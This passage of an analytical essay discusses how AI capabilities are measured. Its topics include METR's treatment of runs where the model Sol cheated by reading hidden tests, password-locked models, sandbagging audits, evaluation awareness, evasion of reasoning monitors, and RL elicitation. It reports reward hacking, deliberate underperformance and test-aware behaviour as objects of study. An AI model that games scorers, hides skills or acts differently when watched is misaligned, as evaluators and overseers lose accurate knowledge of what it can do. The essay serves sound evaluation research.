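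METR's 71-hour figure comes closest to following this protocol, because it leaves out runs in which Sol was trying to satisfy the scorer rather than solve the task. The behavioural test could in principle identify such runs. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts records by date, and the expected output sits in a hidden file. The evaluator could change the task to sorting by name without updating the file. An honest solver would write a different program, while a model that copied the file would submit the old answer. The evaluator could also move the file, which would stop the copier but should not affect an honest solver, since the task is the same.

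METR instead uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This is probably the better method for long programming tasks. Two honest runs can produce quite different programs, so a changed output proves little, and repeating a long run with small variations is expensive. Reviewers can also find the exploit directly by reading the record.

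Discarding the runs in which reviewers found cheating is safe only if the remaining runs are a fair sample, and they may not be. Suppose half of the 100 invented runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and the model cheated mostly on the hard ones.

| Tasks | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheats | Success rate in honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 | 9 | 5 | 80% |
| Hard | 4 | 21 | 25 | 16% |
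| All | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |

If the model had tried on the tasks where it cheated, and had succeeded as often as in its honest runs of the same difficulty, it would have solved four more easy tasks and four more hard ones, for a success rate of 48%. Discarding the runs where it cheated gives 57% instead, because that removes half of the hard runs but only a tenth of the easy ones.

METR's curve avoids part of this error because it relates success to task length instead of averaging over all tasks. If Sol cheated more often on long tasks but otherwise at random, discarding the runs where it cheated would leave the curve in roughly the same place but make its position less certain. That would fit the very wide interval. But if, among tasks of the same length, Sol cheated on the ones it found hardest, the remaining runs would come from tasks it found easier, and the estimate of 71 hours would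 be too high.

The bias could also go the other way. Copying an answer takes fewer steps than working it out, so a model might cheat on tasks it could easily have solved. An evaluator could get some idea of which is happening by checking when the cheating begins. A model that makes several honest attempts and then looks for the hidden tests is probably stuck. If it looks for them immediately, the run provides little evidence about whether it could have solved the task without cheating.

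Some tasks may have no honest runs. If a model cheats on a task nine times out of ten, and the runs are independent, the probability that all six runs will be cheats is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With 44 runs, there would be a 99% chance of at least one honest attempt. But one honest attempt in 44 is poor evidence of reliability, and it may be unusual in other ways.

Counting cheats as failures avoids guessing what the model would have done had it not cheated. But it is too harsh as a measure of skill, because a brilliant programmer who cheated every time would get zero. It also complicates comparisons between models. If Claude Opus 4.6 cheated less often than Sol, their similar horizons could hide a real difference in skill. A firm that wants usable software may still prefer this rule, because it can't use cheated work even from a programmer who could have done the task honestly.

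None of Sosa's three parts explains the cheating runs. The model may have the skill in its weights, its software may be running properly, and its tools may be adequate, while it pursues something other than the task. As with the man who stalled at every junction, somebody has to identify the genuine attempts before applying Sosa's definition. Harding and Sharadin's test is meant to do that, although a language model's aim is not sharply distinct from its situation. METR believes that the prompts and the tasks' exact wording also influence how often models cheat.

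This influence suggests that repairing and rerunning the tasks is better than discarding runs. The protocol already requires several sets of background conditions, so the evaluator can fix the exploit, state more clearly what the task forbids, and test the model again. If the model in the invented example honestly solved 10 of the 30 repaired tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%, and nobody would have to guess x. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it similarly changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or that let a model easily get a high score without doing the work. A capable model may find another exploit in the repaired version, so the evaluator has to check the new runs as well.

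### Is one favourable set of conditions enough?

Sosa requires a competent agent to do well across the circumstances that people treat as normal. Harding and Sharadin require only one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. By their definition, a model that can add only when the prompt opens with a particular line of poetry still counts as able to add. This standard is sensible for a government worried about dangerous uses, because somebody may find that line, but it is a poor guide for a hospital whose staff will never find it.

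For the hospital, Harding and Sharadin use the notion of a deployment-specific ability, which a model has under the conditions of a particular use. Customers can usually change only the prompt, and the developer controls everything else. A model that has memorised a set of answers has such an ability wherever nobody asks it anything new, just as Kevin could earn his living at an auction house that sells only vases he has seen before. A model can also have a general ability that the deployed system lacks. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer before a user sees it, the model can still write such answers, but the filtered system can't provide them.

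Searching through many conditions also brings luck back in. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each query whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 100 prompts on 20 queries each. Any one prompt has about a 2% chance of scoring 75% or more. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)^100 ≈ 88%.

The evaluator would probably find a "set of conditions" in which the model seems much better than it is. Testing the winning prompt on new queries corrects for this. METR guards against the problem by choosing the harness and making its adjustments on a small set of development tasks, then running the model on a separate, larger set.

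A prompt can also give the model too much help. Harding and Sharadin consider a prompt that contains the answer, and they reply that a model which repeats the answer is not trying to do the task. Their reply does not cover prompts that give extensive help without giving the answer. Suppose a prompt explains, for each programming task, which functions to write and in what order. The model writes them, and its program changes when the task changes but not when only the wording does. The model passes the test for trying, although whoever wrote the prompt made the difficult decisions. Whether the model can do the task or can only follow a plan depends on what the evaluator meant by the task, which the definition leaves to the evaluator.

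The definition has the opposite difficulty with a model that never tries. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually changes how often a model tries, not how well it does when it tries. Prompts designed to get around the training still work, which supports their view. But suppose the training were perfect, so that no prompt could produce an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can do the task. The example of the man who cannot bring himself to touch the red candy raised the same problem for the conditional analysis of human ability.

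Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' requirement that some suitable action be practically available to the agent. They can define availability fairly exactly for a language model, which is harder to do for a person. An action's availability is the total probability that the model will produce text that carries it out. If Sol cheats on a task nine times out of ten, honest work on that task would have an availability of about 0.1. But this probability depends on the prompt and the sampling settings, so availability is again relative to a set of conditions.

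### More than one aim can fit the same behaviour

The model that always answered one less than the correct sum passed the test for trying to add, but it would also pass a test for trying to add and then subtract one. It always fails if it was trying to do the first task, but always succeeds if it was trying to do the second. Testing it on other numbers can't show which it was trying to do, because both aims predict the same output for every pair of numbers. Most people would say it was trying to add, because nobody asked it to subtract one, but that reason doesn't come from the model's behaviour.

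Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this limit. A purely behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and any finite set of tests leaves several explanations open. They expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model to see what it represents and computes as it produces an answer.

For a reasoning model, an evaluator can start with its written reasoning. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning, and a passage about where the hidden tests might be is good evidence of what the model was trying to do in that run. Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

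In a long task, a model can also have mixed aims. It might write nearly all of a program honestly, then look at the hidden tests to find its last mistake. The run counts as cheating by METR's definition, but scoring it as a failure ignores a lot of evidence about the model's skill, and scoring it as a success ignores the help. An evaluator who had saved the program at each step could score the version from just before the model looked. If that version passed, the cheating was unnecessary, but if it failed, the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the model would have found the mistake alone.

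A model may also misunderstand the rules. METR counts a strategy as cheating if the task forbids it, but a badly worded task may leave the model to infer what is forbidden. If a model uses an answer file because it mistakes the file for part of its materials, it is trying to do the task as it understands it. The instructions are then at fault, as they are when a patient points to the wrong drawings in a memory test because nobody explained the test properly.

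Open-ended work is harder still. METR announced new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, which should make long horizons easier to estimate, and some tasks that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

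A task like this has no answer file to steal, although a model could still write something that only looks impressive. The test for trying is hard to apply here. Harding and Sharadin admit that for some tasks any change to the input may be relevant, and it is not obvious which changes to a request for a useful evaluation should leave the result the same. The failures look like a lack of skill, since the models produced evaluations when asked, but this is a judgment about what they were trying to do, not a test result.

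### Cheating takes skill too

Getting hidden source code out of a test environment is not easy, because the model has to notice that the code exists, find a way to reach it, and work out how to use it. Such a run can therefore be valuable evidence that the model can break into badly protected software, even if it is no evidence that the model can write a certain program. Harding and Sharadin's analysis allows both conclusions because they concern different tasks. The run may meet the test for trying to defeat the scorer even if it fails the test for trying to write the program.

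METR's times measure how long people take to do the tasks, not how long they would take to cheat on them, so the figure of over 270 hours does not measure Sol's skill including its skill at cheating. If a task takes a person 20 hours to solve and half an hour to exploit, a model that exploits it has done half an hour's worth of human work. To measure skill at cheating in the same way, METR would have to time security specialists looking for the exploits.

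How the evaluator counts a run therefore has to depend on what they want to measure. The cheating runs are missing data in an estimate of how well Sol writes software, but they count as successes in an estimate of the danger it poses to computer systems. Those successes are on tasks that nobody chose for measuring that danger and whose difficulty nobody has measured.

### When the model recognises the test

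All this assumes that a model has the same aims in a test as in ordinary use. METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi adds that the older model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it.

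A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If recognising the test does change its behaviour, its cheating rate there could be higher or lower than in ordinary use. A model might exploit scorers because it knows they are scorers, but work honestly for customers. Another might follow every rule while it believes evaluators are watching, then cut corners afterwards. METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

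An evaluator can treat a model's recognition that it is being tested as one more background condition. The evaluator runs the same task in an environment with obvious signs of a test, such as a folder named after the scorer, and in one that looks like a customer's project. If the model cheats in 30% of runs in the first and 10% in the second, the signs account for the difference, if everything else is equal. The comparison works only if the second environment is convincing. A model that recognises both as tests will behave the same way in each, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that recognition has no effect.

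A model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose. When results on some of OpenAI's biological tests fell slightly with GPT-6.2, thezvi raised this possibility, though more from a general worry about such behaviour than because of the scores.

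## Skills a model has but does not show

A model may also fail a task because its developer prevents it from succeeding. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help attackers and defenders. Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these safeguards, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it.

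In one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.1, but states that its performance on cybersecurity tasks is nearly identical to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This is because a probe screens Fable's internal activity for signs of cybersecurity work, and a separate model helps decide whether to block the exchanges that the probe flags. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers in Fable's place, so testing Fable 5.1 on these tasks would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

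### Filters, refusals and steering

Fable's filter masks the model's skill, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. The filter doesn't change the weights, and the same weights succeed when Anthropic removes it. Its probe reads the model's internal activity without altering it, so the filter is part of the model's situation. The model can attack Firefox even though the product called Fable 5.1 can't.

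A refusal that the developer has trained into the model is harder to classify, because the training changes the weights, and if skill is defined as whatever the weights hold, the training also changes the skill. It is better to call such a refusal a mask, and to speak of a loss of skill only if the training has destroyed the knowledge. Suppose a model refuses to explain a chemical reaction when the question mentions poison, but explains the same reaction when the question is about dye. The model still has the knowledge. Like the phobia of the man who could not touch the red candy, its refusal prevents attempts instead of making them fail. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a model that has lost the knowledge may give the same answers as one that merely refuses.

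Anthropic briefly planned a safeguard that would have made Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, less effective on a narrow set of requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the plan. The model would have kept answering, with no outside filter or trained refusal, but the safeguard would have altered the prompt or steered the model's internal activity. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong objections. According to a change log in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, the safeguard now hands such requests to an Opus model. Steering would have changed the model's condition, much as drink changes a person's, while leaving its weights intact. An outside evaluator would have recorded a low score with no sign that the safeguard had lowered it.

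### Which version to test for dangerous skills

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. It explains that the underlying model's capability matters most for assessing risk, and that vetted customers will have access to that model.

In biology, Mythos 5.1 still has its trained refusals when the filters are off. Anthropic found that these refusals could lower scores in automated tests about known biological weapons, in sessions where experts probed the model for dangerous help, and in trials of how much the model helps people. Several of the results therefore come from a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Two automated tests relevant to novel weapons used the final version of Mythos 5.1.

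The helpful-only version is an imperfect substitute. It came from an earlier stage of training, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Expert reviewers also found that it made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. Anthropic suspects that these faults may be worse in this version than in the final model. Removing a refusal by changing the weights can therefore change the skill as well. Since no version is both final and free of refusals and underperformance, an evaluator estimating the most the model could do should treat the highest score from any version as a lower bound.

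### Models with a password

Further training might show whether a skill is missing or only masked. To check how well this works, evaluators need models that they know have a hidden skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across typical inputs for the task, and possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the capability itself, so a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would not be reasonable in a test of translating single French words.

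The researchers trained models with about seven billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then trained the models further without the password and compared the resulting scores with the models' scores with the password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining errors in programs, and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

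On tasks with long answers, one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries far less information than a whole program. After training on 512 examples from one domain, such as one branch of mathematics, the models usually did as well in the other domains as they did after training on all the domains. This held even when each domain had its own password, although the results varied more on MMLU.

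These results come from favourable cases. When a mediocre model supplied the examples, the locked models recovered only part of their performance, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for correct answers. This worked well for programming but less well for mathematics, where the locked models gave few correct answers to reward. Both results suggest that the method is least reliable for skills beyond those of any available expert, because nobody can write good examples of them.

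The skills may also have been easy to recover because of how the researchers hid them. They taught most of their models the skill first, then added the lock in a short final stage of training. In a smaller experiment with an artificial task, models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples. Greenblatt and colleagues add that real models may hide skills in more complicated ways, and that they did not study developers who deliberately obstruct training that recovers skills. A large recovery from a few examples is therefore strong evidence of a hidden skill, but failing to recover one is only weak evidence that there was none.

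### How well evaluators can detect deliberate underperformance

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Anthropic looked for it in Mythos 5.1 by having another model review 500 transcripts of the helpful-only version in biology tests and 300 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 in cybersecurity tests. The reviewer gave no transcript more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. It rated one transcript as fairly strange, but there the model had garbled a tool call and then produced gibberish.

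If n randomly chosen transcripts contain no cases, the true rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). This upper bound is 0.6% for the biology tests and 1% for the cybersecurity tests, assuming that the reviewer would have recognised every case. That is a big assumption, because the same system card ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Readouts of an early version's internal activity also suggested that it sometimes thought it was being tested without saying so.

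Evaluators can detect some deliberate underperformance, but they can't rule it out. They will probably notice it if the model writes about it or scores below chance, as some people do in effort tests. If the model leaves no such signs, training it on good examples can still recover the withheld skill. Evaluators have no dependable method for a model that underperforms selectively, writes nothing revealing and has skills that nobody can demonstrate to it. Anthropic's audit makes frequent, obvious sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about rare or well-hidden cases.

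### One success in 256 attempts

In the password experiments, the researchers knew that the model already had the skill. When training improves a model, developers usually don't know whether it had the skill before. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about this in the case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common kind of training in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and successful kinds of attempt become more likely. This training may teach the model new skills, or it may only make the model show more often what the base model (the model before this training) could already do.

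Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%.

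One study compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights to further-trained versions of the same models on six mathematics benchmarks, and also on programming and on problems with images. The further-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led its further-trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

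In an invented example, a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | almost 100% | 50% |

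Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but does not enable it to find new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved at least once nearly every problem that its trained version ever solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though this check covered only two problems. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised its success rate well above the base model's, whether it had few attempts or many. This suggests that a model can learn things from a stronger model that it does not learn from its own successes.

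With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would solve 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on an easier benchmark and for five of six on the AIME. The overall pattern was the same in programming, where guessing will almost never produce a program that passes all its tests, so most of the base models' rare successes did not come from guessing.

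### Whether a rare success shows a skill

By Sosa's standard, a 2% success rate would usually be too low to count as a competence, even if one success is almost certain in a long enough run of attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will give about five correct answers in 256 attempts, and a user who can't tell which answers are correct gains almost nothing.

The user is better off if a program can check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can run the model 256 times and keep a version that passes. This is a reliable way to solve the problem, but much of the reliability comes from the tests and the repeated attempts. It seems right to say that the model and checker together can solve the problem, and that the model alone has a weak disposition to do so. That disposition is still a fact about the model's weights, and it matters to anyone assessing danger because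 someone misusing the model may also be able to check results easily.

Allowing more attempts doesn't make it clearer whether a model already has a skill. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, however small, so hardly any training could expand capability by this definition. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore count only what a model can produce within a practical budget. They call training elicitation if it makes such behaviour more likely, and creation if it makes new behaviour possible within that budget. They acknowledge that the classification depends on the budget chosen.

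Their analysis also explains why a rare skill can seem to appear suddenly. They consider training that rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving far from the base model. In the ideal case, if a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0,

odds of success after training = e^(1/β) × odds before training,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that e^(1/β) is 49. A success rate of 2% then rises to 50%, while a rate of 0.01% rises only to about 0.5%. The first change would look like a new skill to anyone who tried each problem once, although the training multiplied the odds by the same factor in both cases.

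### Replies to Yue and colleagues

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests this by tracking only the problems that the base model had failed in every attempt, a non-trivial fraction of which became solvable during training. Updating the model only on problems that it had failed in all eight of its training attempts raised its pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems that it already often solved tended to lower the score.

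The first of these results needs a control, because the base model could solve some of these problems with more attempts and no training. If it solves a problem 0.3% of the time, it has a 46% chance of failing in all 256 attempts and a 54% chance of solving the problem in the next 256. The gain from training on failed problems is better evidence, because that comparison uses all the problems on each benchmark.

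Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would let the trained models overtake their base models. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a study of prolonged training, as arguing that such training lets a model solve some problems that its base model could not solve despite extensive sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL's results as mixed, with continued gains on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike the training problems, but plateaus on others.

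*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside a model. It identifies 13 internal features whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and significant by the end. The paper concludes that training built the corresponding behaviour from scratch. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, since an early association may have been too weak to detect, and a new feature might combine older ones.

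A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. On this view, training mostly makes a model more consistent where it already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. This is plausible and would explain why experiments with different models and tasks disagree, but it doesn't give an evaluator a way to classify a particular improvement.

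### Telling elicitation from teaching

The password experiments suggest using the amount of training data as a criterion. One worked example cannot contain the whole skill of programming, so a model that programs well after seeing one must have had most of the skill already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this idea exact. They note that accuracy before training cannot separate a latent skill from an absent one, since both may start at zero, and that accuracy can improve with more data in either case. They instead measure how much useful information the model absorbs from its training data:

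EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to training example i, given the model's predictions just before it learns from that example. The more probability the model gives the correct answer, the fewer bits are needed. L is the average number of bits needed per new example after training, and the sum is over all the training examples.

Two models might each learn to answer yes-or-no questions from 1,000 examples. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model guesses for ten examples and then drops straight to its final loss, so it absorbs 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 bits. The second improves evenly over all 1,000 examples and absorbs about 450 bits. The two models score the same as each other both before and after training, but training seems to have elicited a skill the first model already had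 and taught the second a new one.

A model can still learn something new from a small amount of information. For example, it can learn who won yesterday's election from one sentence, even though its weights did not contain the answer. A model may also improve quickly at first only because it has learned the required answer format, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from gaining a capability.

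Transfer is a second criterion. If practice in algebra restores a model's geometry, the geometry was probably there already, as it was in the password-locked models. But good teaching also transfers, since a pupil who learns a general rule can apply it to problems the teacher never mentioned.

Speed of recovery is a third criterion for whether a model has a skill it does not show. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that models trained on the code numbers of medical terms learned the codes they already partly knew sooner than the others, mostly within four to eight passes through the training data. The driver who regains his skill in a week after fifteen years off the road is a similar case. But a model may learn an easy new fact faster than it recovers a difficult old skill, so the criterion works best when comparing items of similar difficulty.

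These criteria lead to different conclusions about an experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* They invented four symbolic systems that models could not have memorised. In one, each element is a group of three letters, and combining two elements means adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Combining "A, C, Z" with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". The researchers trained models from three families on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five.

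The base models had failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those they solved was about 60%. Luck cannot explain such a large change. Wang and colleagues take failure despite exhaustive sampling to mean that a model lacks the capability to solve a problem, so they conclude that the training created new capabilities.

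Their explanation makes the change look less like a new skill. If a model gets each operation right 30% of the time, it completes five in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Raising the rate to 70% per operation raises that probability to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The training has only made the model better at operations it could already do, but a problem that seemed impossible becomes solvable. At 0.24%, the base model would have a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000. Whether the skill counts as new therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers sampled.

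| Criterion | Result in the experiment | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Success before training | None in 128 attempts | Teaching |
| Amount of data | 12,800 training problems, against one or a few hundred examples for the password-locked models | Teaching |
| Transfer | From single operations to chains of up to five | Elicitation |
| Speed | 100 training steps, against 832 for one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested | Elicitation |

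The disagreement is smaller once we specify the task. For a single operation, the training improved a skill the models already partly had. For a chain of five operations, the base models were too unreliable to count as having the skill at any ordinary budget, but some of the trained models were reliable enough. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had done well before.

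The distinction between eliciting and teaching matters for safety mainly because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, while teaching a new one takes more information. Whether we call the change eliciting or teaching, it took few resources here. Anyone with the weights, a program to check answers and 12,800 one-step problems could have trained the base models to solve many of the longer problems. An evaluator who stopped after 128 failed attempts would have missed that possibility.

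## Estimating skill and task demands together: the Animal-AI experiments

An evaluator can also estimate a model's skill without training it further, by comparing its results on many tasks that make different demands. Suppose a robot fails to fetch a ball that rolled behind one of three walls. It may not understand that the ball still exists, may have forgotten which wall hides it, or may be unable to get round the wall. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and on others that need careful movement, the first explanation becomes the most likely. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. The method uses formulas, which they call a measurement layout, to link what each task demands to what the agent can do.

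### Sixty-eight agents looking for a reward

Their first data came from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs had to find and reach a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. The organisers had adapted the tasks from experiments with animals and children. Burden and colleagues used the results of 68 contestants on 69 simple tasks, knowing nothing about how the programs were designed. They coded four features of each task: the reward's size, its distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it was in front of, beside or behind the agent.

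They described each agent by four numbers as well. Two were abilities, navigation and vision. The others were a preference for left or right and a noise level, which covers results that the rest of the description does not explain. Most of the formulas use the logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73% and σ(−1) is 27%. For an agent with navigation ability N and a reward at distance D, the chance of getting there is

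σ(N − D × (1 + B/2) + L).

B is 0 if the reward is in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is beside it and 1 if it is behind. L is positive when the reward is on the side the agent prefers and negative when it is on the other side. Ability, N, is measured in the same unit as distance, so an agent with N = 2.5 reaches a reward 2.5 units straight ahead half the time. If that agent has no preference for either side, it has a 73% chance of reaching a reward 1.5 units straight ahead, but only a 56% chance if the reward is the same distance behind it.

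A similar formula subtracts the demand that a small reward places on vision from the agent's visual ability. The layout then multiplies the probability of seeing the reward by the probability of reaching it, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from moving well. If the chance of seeing the reward is 50% and the chance of reaching it is 80%, the predicted chance of success is 40%. Finally, the noise level pulls this prediction towards a value that is the same for every task.

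To estimate an agent's four numbers, Burden and colleagues first treated every level of navigation and vision as equally likely. A sampling program then drew 2,000 combinations of values, in which combinations that better predicted the agent's 69 results appeared more often. They used the average of the draws as the estimate and the spread as a measure of its uncertainty. The program handles each agent separately, whereas with the methods usually used for school tests, a pupil's estimated ability can change when other pupils join the sample. That would be inconvenient in AI evaluation, where new models appear every month.

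| Agent | Tasks solved | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 |
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 |
| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 |

Juohmaru and AirbrainNM have the same score but seem to have different strengths. However, the standard deviations after the ± signs are large, and 69 tasks are too few to be confident about either pair of estimates. The estimates of preferences are no more certain. The agent Thursday, which solved 30% of the tasks, had an estimated preference for the right of 1.14 ± 0.76. If that is correct, the bias made a reward on its left as hard to reach as if the reward were nearly one unit further away and the agent had no bias.

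Burden and colleagues also hid a fifth of the tasks, estimated the abilities from the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They repeated this 15 times. For agents that solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, predictions that used the task's layout were more accurate than predictions from the agent's overall success rate. When an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, its overall success rate is already enough to predict most results.

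### Thirty agents with known weaknesses

Good predictions do not show that the estimated abilities are right, and nobody knew the contestants' true abilities, so the estimates could not be checked against them. Burden and colleagues therefore split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents, each with its own rule for when it would succeed, and generated their results. Team B received only the results and had to work out what each agent could do.

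The 2,188 tasks concerned object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In one kind of task, a reward drops behind a screen and the agent has to choose a ramp, with no way back if it chooses wrongly. Many control tasks had the same ramps and lava but kept the reward in view. If an agent also fails these, its problem may be with using ramps rather than with object permanence.

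Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. The researchers compared predictions using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Agent as Team A designed it | Team B's conclusion | Brier score, layout | Brier score, overall success rate |
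|---|---|---|---|
| Has object permanence, usually fails near lava | Trouble with lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| Always succeeds | No weakness | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| Has object permanence, poor memory | Poor memory, slightly weak object permanence | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| Finds hidden rewards only in the cup tasks | Weak object permanence, trouble with platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |
| No object permanence, goes where it last saw the reward | No weakness | 0.026 | 0.007 |

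The layout predicted better than the overall success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. For the agent that always succeeds, its Brier score was 0.022, about the same as predicting an 85% chance of success every time. Burden and colleagues explain that a method that starts out undecided can never become certain. The formulas may also contribute to this uncertainty, since even the highest possible visual ability gives only about an 80% chance of seeing the smallest rewards.

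Predictions for the fourth agent in the table were the most accurate of the five, but its diagnosis was wrong. Team B's layout did not record each task's type. The cup tasks were the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so "fails with platforms" and "succeeds only with cups" predicted the same results. A cup task with a platform would have distinguished the two explanations. A milder confusion affected the agent with poor memory. Team B had assumed that object permanence depends on memory, so the agent's low memory estimate also lowered its object permanence estimate.

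The last agent is more worrying, because Team B credited it with an ability it lacked. Its simple rule fails only in some of the tasks where the lights go out while the reward rolls behind a screen. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks tested object permanence in that way. Burden and colleagues suggest giving such tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That would help, but the evaluator first has to anticipate the shortcut that the tasks need to expose.

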